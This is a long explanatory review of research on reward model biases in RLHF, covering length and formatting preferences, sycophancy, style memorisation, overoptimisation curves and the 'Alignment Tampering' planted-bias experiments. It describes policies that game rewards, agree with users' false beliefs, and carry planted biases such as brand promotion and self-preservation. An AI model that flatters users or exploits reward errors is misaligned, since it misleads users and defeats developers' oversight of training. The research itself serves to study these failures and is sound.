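These counts are for the collection's first version. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the second, which has about 77,000 pairs. It omits some pairs labelled by ArmoRM, but the proportions are nearly the same. The human share overstates how often people compared answers. In 6,709 of those pairs, the labels recorded whether a request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into choices by rule, choosing refusals for harmful requests and rejecting them for harmless ones. Only 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the total, reflect people's ratings of how helpful the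 answers were.

The 65.5% is therefore mostly a fact about ArmoRM, and it doesn't show that reward models magnified a human bias. ArmoRM has its own biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that it scored answers with bold text above the same answers without bold 98% of the time, though it was neutral about lists.

The reward models still differ from the people who judged the test pairs, regardless of who labelled the training data. If ArmoRM also favours long, vague answers, the four reward models may have accurately learned this preference from their main rater. Otherwise, they acquired it in some other way. Bharadwaj and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by scoring the test pairs with ArmoRM, but they did not report doing so.

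### How little biased data is enough

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately biased a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the winner had bold text or a list and the loser was the same answer without that formatting. After training, they tested each reward model on 200 further pairs that differed only in the format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

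| Biased pairs added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The collection had at most about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, chance alone can move a result by about seven percentage points, so the first increase for bold text may be noise. The later increases are much too large to be explained by chance.

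Just 500 biased pairs were enough partly because the researchers had removed all other examples of the format, leaving nothing in the data to contradict them. The answers in each added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could lower its training loss on these pairs only by rewarding the format. The same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where some answers with lists lose to better answers without them.

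Ordinary data can still bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model FsfairX, whose 700,000 training pairs had bold text in 2.40% of winning answers and 1.74% of losing ones. It scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of test pairs. Emojis were slightly rarer in winning answers (0.49%) than in losing ones (0.61%), and the version with emojis scored higher only 15% of the time. For all six formats tested, the reward model's preference matched the direction of the imbalance in its training data. The size of the imbalance did not reliably predict how often the format won, perhaps because the test results count only which version scored higher, not by how much.

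### Recognising which model wrote the answer

Lists and bold text are easy to see, but a reward model can also use traits that raters would never name. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that reward models learned to favour the style of particular language models. The main evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds rated answers by 21 models. The reward models never received the names of the 21 models, so they could recognise them only from the writing.

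The researchers wanted to separate the general rules a reward model learns from what it memorises about single pairs. They trained the model 25 times on different parts of the data, so that each pair was included 20 times and left out five times. For each pair, they compared the average probability the model gave to the actual winner when it had trained on the pair and when it had not. If the averages were 90% and 40%, the 50-point difference would measure how much the model had memorised about that pair.

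On pairs they had not trained on, the reward models tended to give higher scores to answers from generally popular language models. They predicted much less accurately when an answer from an unpopular model had won. They did better on such pairs if they had trained on them, because they had memorised the exceptions. Similarly, they could predict wins by longer and more complex answers on pairs they had not seen, but had to memorise wins by shorter ones.

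A reward model can predict ratings partly by recognising which model wrote an answer, because people did prefer some models to others. While the same models keep appearing, this shortcut raises its accuracy, including on test pairs drawn from the same collection, so the developer will see nothing wrong. The shortcut becomes unreliable when a normally weak model writes the better answer, or when a new model writes in the style of a popular one.

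All the answers in the second collection Verhoeven and colleagues studied came from one model, so the reward models could not learn to tell authors apart. They memorised something about the raters instead. They were worse at predicting unseen choices by raters with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a later recruitment round. These raters did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, so the researchers attribute the effect to how the data were collected.

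The reward models in this research had only about a billion parameters, though a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The estimates are noisy because each pair was absent from only five training runs. They are also only associations, because the researchers did not test whether rewriting an answer in another model's style changed its score.

### Biases in newer reward models

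Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models, most near the top of a public ranking, and one from 2023 based on the language model DeBERTa. They found biases in all five, but the length bias had changed direction.

To measure it, they used school mathematics problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. Each problem had an incorrect solution (about 184 words on average), a correct one (about 171) and a padded version of the correct one (about 477). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

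| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, and it appeared to do well on padded solutions only because it favoured longer ones. The newer models could distinguish them, but they penalised padding so heavily that they more often scored a wrong solution above a right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. A developer may reasonably want to penalise padding, but not so heavily that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one.

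Despite this reversal, newer reward models still favour longer answers in some settings. On a broad benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length (correlation 0.27), though the longer answers there may also have been better. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, all trained on the 2024 Skywork collection, favoured the longer version in most pairs. The direction of the bias thus depends on both the training data and the kind of question.

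To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this hedge and the wrong one did not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also tended to penalise the hedge when the answer was wrong. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 0.7% of the time. However, one model favoured the hedge on one dataset.

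To test for sycophancy, they used only questions for which a reward model had given the right option its highest score, and then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The newer models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 58% of cases, and DeBERTa did so in 63%. An inability to identify the right answer can't explain these changes, because the models had scored it highest before the suggestion was added.

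Fein and colleagues used a different method from Verhoeven and colleagues and also found that reward models are sensitive to the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers and calculated how probable each one was under a given language model, compared with its typical probability under nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under one model resembles that model's writing. Ignoring the sign, the correlation between this measure and the reward models' scores averaged about 0.1, and was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. These correlations are weak, and answers in a particular style could score higher because they are better.

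Moving the correct option to a different place in a question's list of options also changed some reward models' accuracy. When the options appeared in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On another set of questions, its accuracy did not change. This bias probably does not come from raters' taste, because the answer stays the same.

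None of these tests compares the reward models with the people or models whose choices they learned from, so the tests cannot show how a bias got into a reward model. They do hint that reward models inherit some bias from the language models they start from. The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models. Padding lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Qwen-8B by about 14 points and lowered the accuracy of the same-sized Skywork-Llama-8B by about half as much.

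### Leanings from the starting model

A reward model begins as a language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that learning remains in ten leading reward models, each based on a model from Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer.

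Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same choices. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom". The new research used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

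Llama-based and Gemma-based models both had more words about relationships than about achievement among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was moderately larger for Gemma-based models. Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about achievement, while Gemma-based models had five about relationships and none about achievement.

The researchers traced the difference to the language models themselves. DPO depends on the fact that a reward can describe the change from one model to another, and the same mathematics works for any two models. Up to a positive scaling factor and an added constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama for a one-word answer is

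log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma)

A word has a higher reward if Llama is more likely than Gemma to give it. Christian and colleagues weighted the logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models, because words that neither model would use could otherwise dominate the result. They compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one, and the gap generally grew with model size.

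To rule out other explanations, they trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 choices from the Skywork collection. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. About 100,000 choices from another source largely removed the gap, but reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after that many choices.

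More data can therefore weaken an inherited leaning, although how much is needed depends on the starting models. A pair of reward models from other researchers still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 choices. But their training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved its leanings too.

The experiment shows that a reward model's scores can depend on something absent from the raters' choices. It does not show that a reward model inherits a preference for length or flattery, because one-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot replies, and preferring "Freedom" is not an error in the way that preferring a wrong sum is.

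### Many rewards fit the same choices

The starting model can influence the reward model because raters' choices only partly determine the reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change any predictions, but it causes problems when two traits occur together.

Suppose the reward depends on accuracy and length:

score gap = w₁ × difference in accuracy + w₂ × difference in length

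If one answer in every training pair is both one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and raters choose it 75% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers is 1.10. Any weights on accuracy and length that add up to 1.10 fit these ratings equally well, but they give different reward gaps for a new pair in which the more accurate answer is shorter.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted share for the accurate answer, training pairs | Predicted share for the accurate answer, new pair |
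|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |

A million more pairs of the same kind would not help, because all three reward functions would predict them equally well. For the same reason, a test on held-out pairs from the same collection would not show which one the reward model had learned.

Real datasets contain exceptions, but a few exceptions have little effect on what the reward model learns. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the accurate answer is shorter in 2% of pairs. The function that rewards only length then has an average penalty of 0.573, compared with 0.562 for the correct function. With enough data, training could pick up this difference. In practice, the reward model may learn to reward whichever trait its starting model already represents most clearly, and length is much easier to recognise than accuracy.

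Experiments by Christian and colleagues are the closest evidence here that this happens in practice. Reward models trained on identical choices with identical settings gave different rewards when their starting models differed. The gap shrank with more data, so some of it must have come from limited data and training rather than from choices that could never determine the reward, however many were collected.

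### Pooling raters who disagree

Even complete data can mislead when raters want different things. Developers usually train the reward model on everyone's choices pooled together, without identifying who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each answer by its total win rate against all the others.

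When the penalty is at its lowest, the model's predicted wins for each answer add up to its actual wins. A higher-scoring answer has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so if raters compare every pair equally often, it must also have more total wins.

Suppose 100 raters compare three correct answers to the earlier question about freezing cooked rice: one sentence, five bullet points and a full page. Sixty rank the sentence first, then the bullet points, then the page. The other 40 like more detail and rank the bullet points first, then the page, then the sentence. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the one in each column.

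| Answer | Against the sentence | Against the bullet points | Against the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Five bullet points | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Full page | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A majority of raters prefers the sentence to each of the other answers, but the bullet points win the most comparisons overall. The fitted reward model scores the bullet points about 0.31 above the sentence and predicts that they will beat it 58% of the time, when they actually beat it 40% of the time. This error occurs even though no rater made a mistake and the developer collected every comparison.

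The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the full page, the sentence would score 0.41 above the bullet points. Every rater placed the page below the bullet points, and those wins raise the bullet points' total. If developers include many very long answers in the comparisons, a moderately long answer can therefore score higher than a short one that most raters prefer.

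## Why does stronger optimisation make the bias worse?

A reward model that only slightly favours a trait can produce a policy that shows the trait in almost every answer. In the exact solution to the training objective, a small reward advantage multiplies an answer's odds over a lower-scoring one by a factor that grows exponentially with β, the optimisation strength.

### When a trait becomes more common

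Shapira and colleagues used this solution to derive the exact condition under which a trait spreads. Let g be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for an answer that lacks it, and let r be the reward. Then

new share − starting share = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's answers. Cov is the covariance over the same answers, which is the average of the product of the two quantities minus the product of their averages. Training makes a trait more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that the starting model's answers with the trait have a larger average weight, exp(β × r), than those without it.

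Suppose that 62% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. This corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. The starting model agrees in 20% of its answers. For simplicity, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correcting answer scores 0. At β = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of exp(0.5), or 1.65, and a correcting answer has a weight of 1. The average weight Z is 0.2 × 1.65 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.13, and the covariance is 0.2 × 1.65 − 0.2 × 1.13 = 0.104. Dividing 0.104 by 1.13 gives 0.092, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to about 29%.

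| Optimisation strength (β) | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 10 | 148 | 97% |

The raters' preference is the same 62% in every row. Only the strength of the push differs.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula can also be written as

new share − starting share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

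where p is the starting share, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. If p is close to zero, there is little for training to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model that is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively protected. That is true only up to a point. If the starting model in the example agreed with false beliefs just 1% of the time, the share would reach 7% at β = 4 and 60% at β = 10.

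Best-of-N selection, in which a developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, follows a similar rule:

new share − starting share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. In the example, every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, so the selected answer agrees unless all N candidates correct the user. The probability that it agrees is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same with a score gap of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Real scores vary within each group, so a gap that small would have much less effect in practice.

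### Average rewards and extreme rewards

When optimisation is very weak, the condition is simpler. Agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win nearly all their comparisons and still have the lower average reward, because a few large losses can outweigh many small wins.

Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and beat corrections 62% of the time, while one in ten is so fawning that it loses 99.5% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons overall. But if corrections score 0, a 62% win rate corresponds to a score of about 0.5 and a 99.5% loss rate to a score of −5.29, so the average reward for agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5.29 = −0.08, slightly below the score for corrections.

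Very weak training would therefore make this model agree less, but the effect soon reverses as training gets stronger. At β = 1, the fawning answers, which raters hate, have almost no weight, while the polite ones, which raters mildly prefer, have a weight of 1.65, so agreement rises from 20% to 27%. In this example, comparing average rewards gives the wrong direction of change for any β above about 0.06.

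Extreme rewards can also favour the truth. If 1% of the corrections in the original example are so good that they score 2, agreement still rises to 28% at β = 1. At β = 4, however, each of these corrections has a weight of nearly 3,000, and agreement falls to 6%. Shapira and colleagues generalise this case. Stronger optimisation makes a bias worse only if biased answers remain well represented among those with the highest rewards.

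### Testing the condition on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

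The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, that language model was also more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than before.

The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the formula almost guaranteed the direction of the change. The test does show that scores for answers written to instructions also predicted the outcome for answers that another model wrote freely. The measured preference may partly be for style, because an instruction to support the user tends to produce a more encouraging and assertive tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. The 30 to 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate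 for small reward models, since those tested had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

Most prompts favoured correction, but the same training can make a model more truthful about one misconception and less truthful about another, so no single rule covers all sycophancy. The formula also gives the size of the penalty on agreement that would exactly cancel the growth.

### Goodhart's law

The formula shows how a trait spreads, but not when the intended quality begins to fall. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Answer length illustrates most of them.

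The mildest problem is noise. If the reward is the true quality plus independent random error, the answers with the highest rewards will include many that were lucky. When quality and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, half of any gain in reward comes from better quality and the rest from error. The policy's quality then rises more slowly than its reward, but it still rises, so noise of this kind can't explain a fall in quality.

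A second cause is that a feature can correlate with quality even though increasing it does not improve quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words to an answer does not add information. Quality also becomes likely to fall when the policy produces answers outside the range of the original comparisons. Longer answers may be better up to 300 words, and a reward model that has seen nothing longer may keep giving higher scores to longer answers up to 2,000 words. Gao and colleagues expected such extrapolation to be the main reason quality fell in their experiments. Finally, a capable policy might deliberately manipulate the reward. Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 models could do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

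### The overoptimisation curves

In place of human raters, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they call the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10,000 for testing. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

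The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. With a and b as constants to be fitted:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how soon they turn into losses. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the KL divergence is almost exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the researchers could calculate it from N instead of measuring it.

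For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidate answers. Drawing more candidates would raise the proxy reward but lower the gold reward. Halving b would double the peak gold reward and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

The researchers chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, not by deriving them from a theory, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. However, they chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000.

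Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so the gold reward peaked higher and later. More comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, though a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. The size of the policy mattered less, though only two sizes were compared. The policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher level and gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

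A KL penalty gave little protection in these experiments. At any distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, which only had the effect of ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for another.

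The gold reward comes from the InstructGPT reward model, which learned from human rankings. If the raters favoured long answers, the model probably does too, and a drift towards longer answers would then appear as an improvement in the experiment. The falling part of the curve therefore reflects only the learning gap. In ordinary training, a policy at the peak of such a curve could already be past the point where rater bias began to lower the intended quality.

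### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

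The amount of selection required limits K. The best of N draws from a bell curve is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and best-of-N has a KL divergence of about ln N. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as it does early in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The limit on M arises in a similar way. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the answers are unrelated, the comparisons contain no information about other answers, so the best possible use of the data is to pick the best of 2M draws. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation cannot raise the achievable gain, and it risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

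Extra comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), squaring the number of comparisons M, say from 600 to 360,000, would raise the gain by only 41%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

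The evidence against fast growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation and the square root explained 99.2%. That difference is too small to separate them, though tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. The theory also assumes that the answers are unrelated, whereas a real reward model learns from traits that many answers share, so the close fit is an empirical finding that the proof doesn't fully explain.

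Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with about a third of the labels reversed at random. The same pattern appeared, with a slightly looser fit. But the gold reward again came from a model, so the experiment did not include the biases that raters share. The researchers also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training policies. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

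### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different penalty functions, and ran each at seven optimisation strengths. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

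For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the researchers let the policy move further from the starting model. Runs with loose KL limits did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. The largest one overoptimised less, and with IPO its win rate declined little or not at all.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall, but they don't establish which formula best describes it.

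DPO can drift in this way because it controls only the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair. During training, the probabilities of both the winning and the losing answers often fall, and the lost probability goes to other answers, about which the data contain no direct information. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries improve as the two probabilities start to fall, but get worse beyond a certain point.

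They also measured how well an answer's length alone could predict its implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. Length predicted the reward much better in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and better under tight KL limits than under loose ones. The researchers suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features. A tight limit may therefore reduce the total change in the policy while directing a larger share of it towards length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation, so the models must have exploited other features too.

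A developer could easily miss the problem because, for DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting raters' choices had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries. GPT-4's judgements are only a stand-in for quality, so any bias that GPT-4 shares with the raters would count as an improvement.

### When a KL limit fails

A KL limit is supposed to keep the policy close to answers on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail. It treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the starting model.

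Such a policy almost always copies the starting model but very rarely gives an answer with an enormous error in its favour. The table compares a heavy tail, in which an error above t has probability 1/t², with a light tail, in which it has probability exp(−t). In both rows, the rare answers add at least 10 to the average reward.

| Size of error | How often the policy gives such an answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
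|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the reward error has a heavy tail, a policy that produces more extreme errors can reach the same average reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. This doesn't work if the tail is light, because huge errors are then too improbable under the starting model.

The result is more hopeful when the error is light-tailed. If the error is also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises usefulness without limit. But the theorem doesn't require the error to stay small. Training would raise the reward partly through usefulness and partly through the error, so a bias could keep growing while the answers improved. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

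Their negative result shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them, which depends on the details of the training. They do argue that the danger is real when developers fix the KL divergence at a target value. Once the reward from extreme errors is large, the policy loses less reward by giving up some quality than by producing those errors less often. An upper limit on the reward would rule out the catastrophic case.

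Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. The result was less clear for random sequences of tokens. The researchers also searched for text with an extreme reward. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The two reward models therefore seemed safe from this failure, though the researchers warn that future sources of reward may not be.

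Rater bias alone is unlikely to produce errors of this size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 10 means raters would choose one answer over the other at odds of about 22,000 to 1, and no ordinary set of ratings could establish such odds. Extreme scores are more likely to arise when a reward model extrapolates to text unlike anything raters have judged. A KL limit can also fail to contain rater bias because agreeing with users or adding a list doesn't require rare, bizarre text. A policy can do either far more often while staying fairly close to the starting model.

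### Bias carried by a model's better answers

A trait can become more common even if raters don't favour it. The covariance formula depends on which of the starting model's answers have high rewards, whatever the reason. If the model's better answers also tend to be biased, raters who choose purely on quality will tend to choose biased answers, and training will reinforce both the quality and the bias.

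To demonstrate this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI", often irrelevantly, or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

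When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the preference pairs it judged, and only the loser did in 0.12%. When people judged the answers instead, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices nevertheless gave the higher score to the version with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content.

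The table shows how often answers mentioned "AI" before and after optimisation. The first three rows use the main model.

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, biased answers only slightly better | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Best of 16, link present for all prompts | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B model | 10.0% | 21.4% |
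| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B model | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The main model's answers improved in quality as the bias grew, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training was succeeding. The bias also spread beyond the prompts the researchers had targeted. Before PPO and DPO, the main model mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of answers to prompts with "can you" and 11.8% of answers to prompts without it. Afterwards, it mentioned "AI" in 100% of answers, whether or not the prompt contained "can you".

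When the biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not grow. This is strong evidence that the bias grew in the main experiments because it was linked with quality. Best-of-N selection also amplified nine other biases that the researchers built in the same way, including sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Nike, and self-preservation.

The last two rows of the table show a separate test. Hahm and colleagues trained ordinary models, in which quality and the keyword were not linked, using reward models fitted to the biased preference data. The keyword became more common, so the data alone can pass the bias to another model. But the effect was much smaller, and with the 500 test prompts used in the main experiments, a rise from 11% to 15% could be due to chance.

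Replacing the reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred answers without the keyword "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N still made the keyword more common. The biased starting model's good answers contained it and its poor answers did not, so the keyword covaried with the reward even though the reward models did not favour it.

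The researchers created the link between quality and bias themselves, although the phrase "alignment tampering" may suggest a model that schemes to protect its biases. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. As a sign that this might happen, they cite earlier research in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed a political leaning.

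## What happens to the trained models?

Hahm and colleagues deliberately planted the bias they studied. Other researchers have studied ordinary preference-based training by comparing models before and after it, and companies have traced odd habits in their products back to training. The researchers' experiments give firmer evidence about causes, because a researcher can change one part of the training and keep the rest the same, whereas a company usually changes several parts at once and has to infer the cause from the result.

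### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's benefit comes from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, human raters chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from readers' votes on a website for technical questions. RLCD had no raters. Instead, a language model wrote two answers to each prompt, one of which it was told to do badly, and the other was labeled as preferred.

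Training with PPO made the answers longer on all three datasets. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. Gains within these groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack model's answers were already close to the maximum length when training began, so they had little room to grow.

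The 2% is uncertain because few of the trained model's WebGPT answers were as short as the starting model's. When a stronger KL penalty held the answers to about 120 tokens instead of 230, the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained a policy on length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

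The reward is highest when the answer matches the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer half that long scores 0.5. For comparison, the researchers also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Twelve simulated raters, built on OpenAI's models, compared each method's answers with the starting model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows how often each method won and the average length of its answers in tokens.

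| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only policy did about as well as the ordinary one in every setting. On WebGPT its answers were half as long, so the ordinary reward model encouraged an extra 112 tokens that added almost no wins.

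Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that simulated raters may favour long answers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-only policy's answer but won less often. They suspect that the KL penalty helped, because repetitive padding would take the policy far from its starting model, so the penalty may have pushed it to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

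In the experiment, a reward for length alone produced most of the improvement these raters measured. The ordinary reward models may also have responded to other features of the answers, and no people judged the answers.

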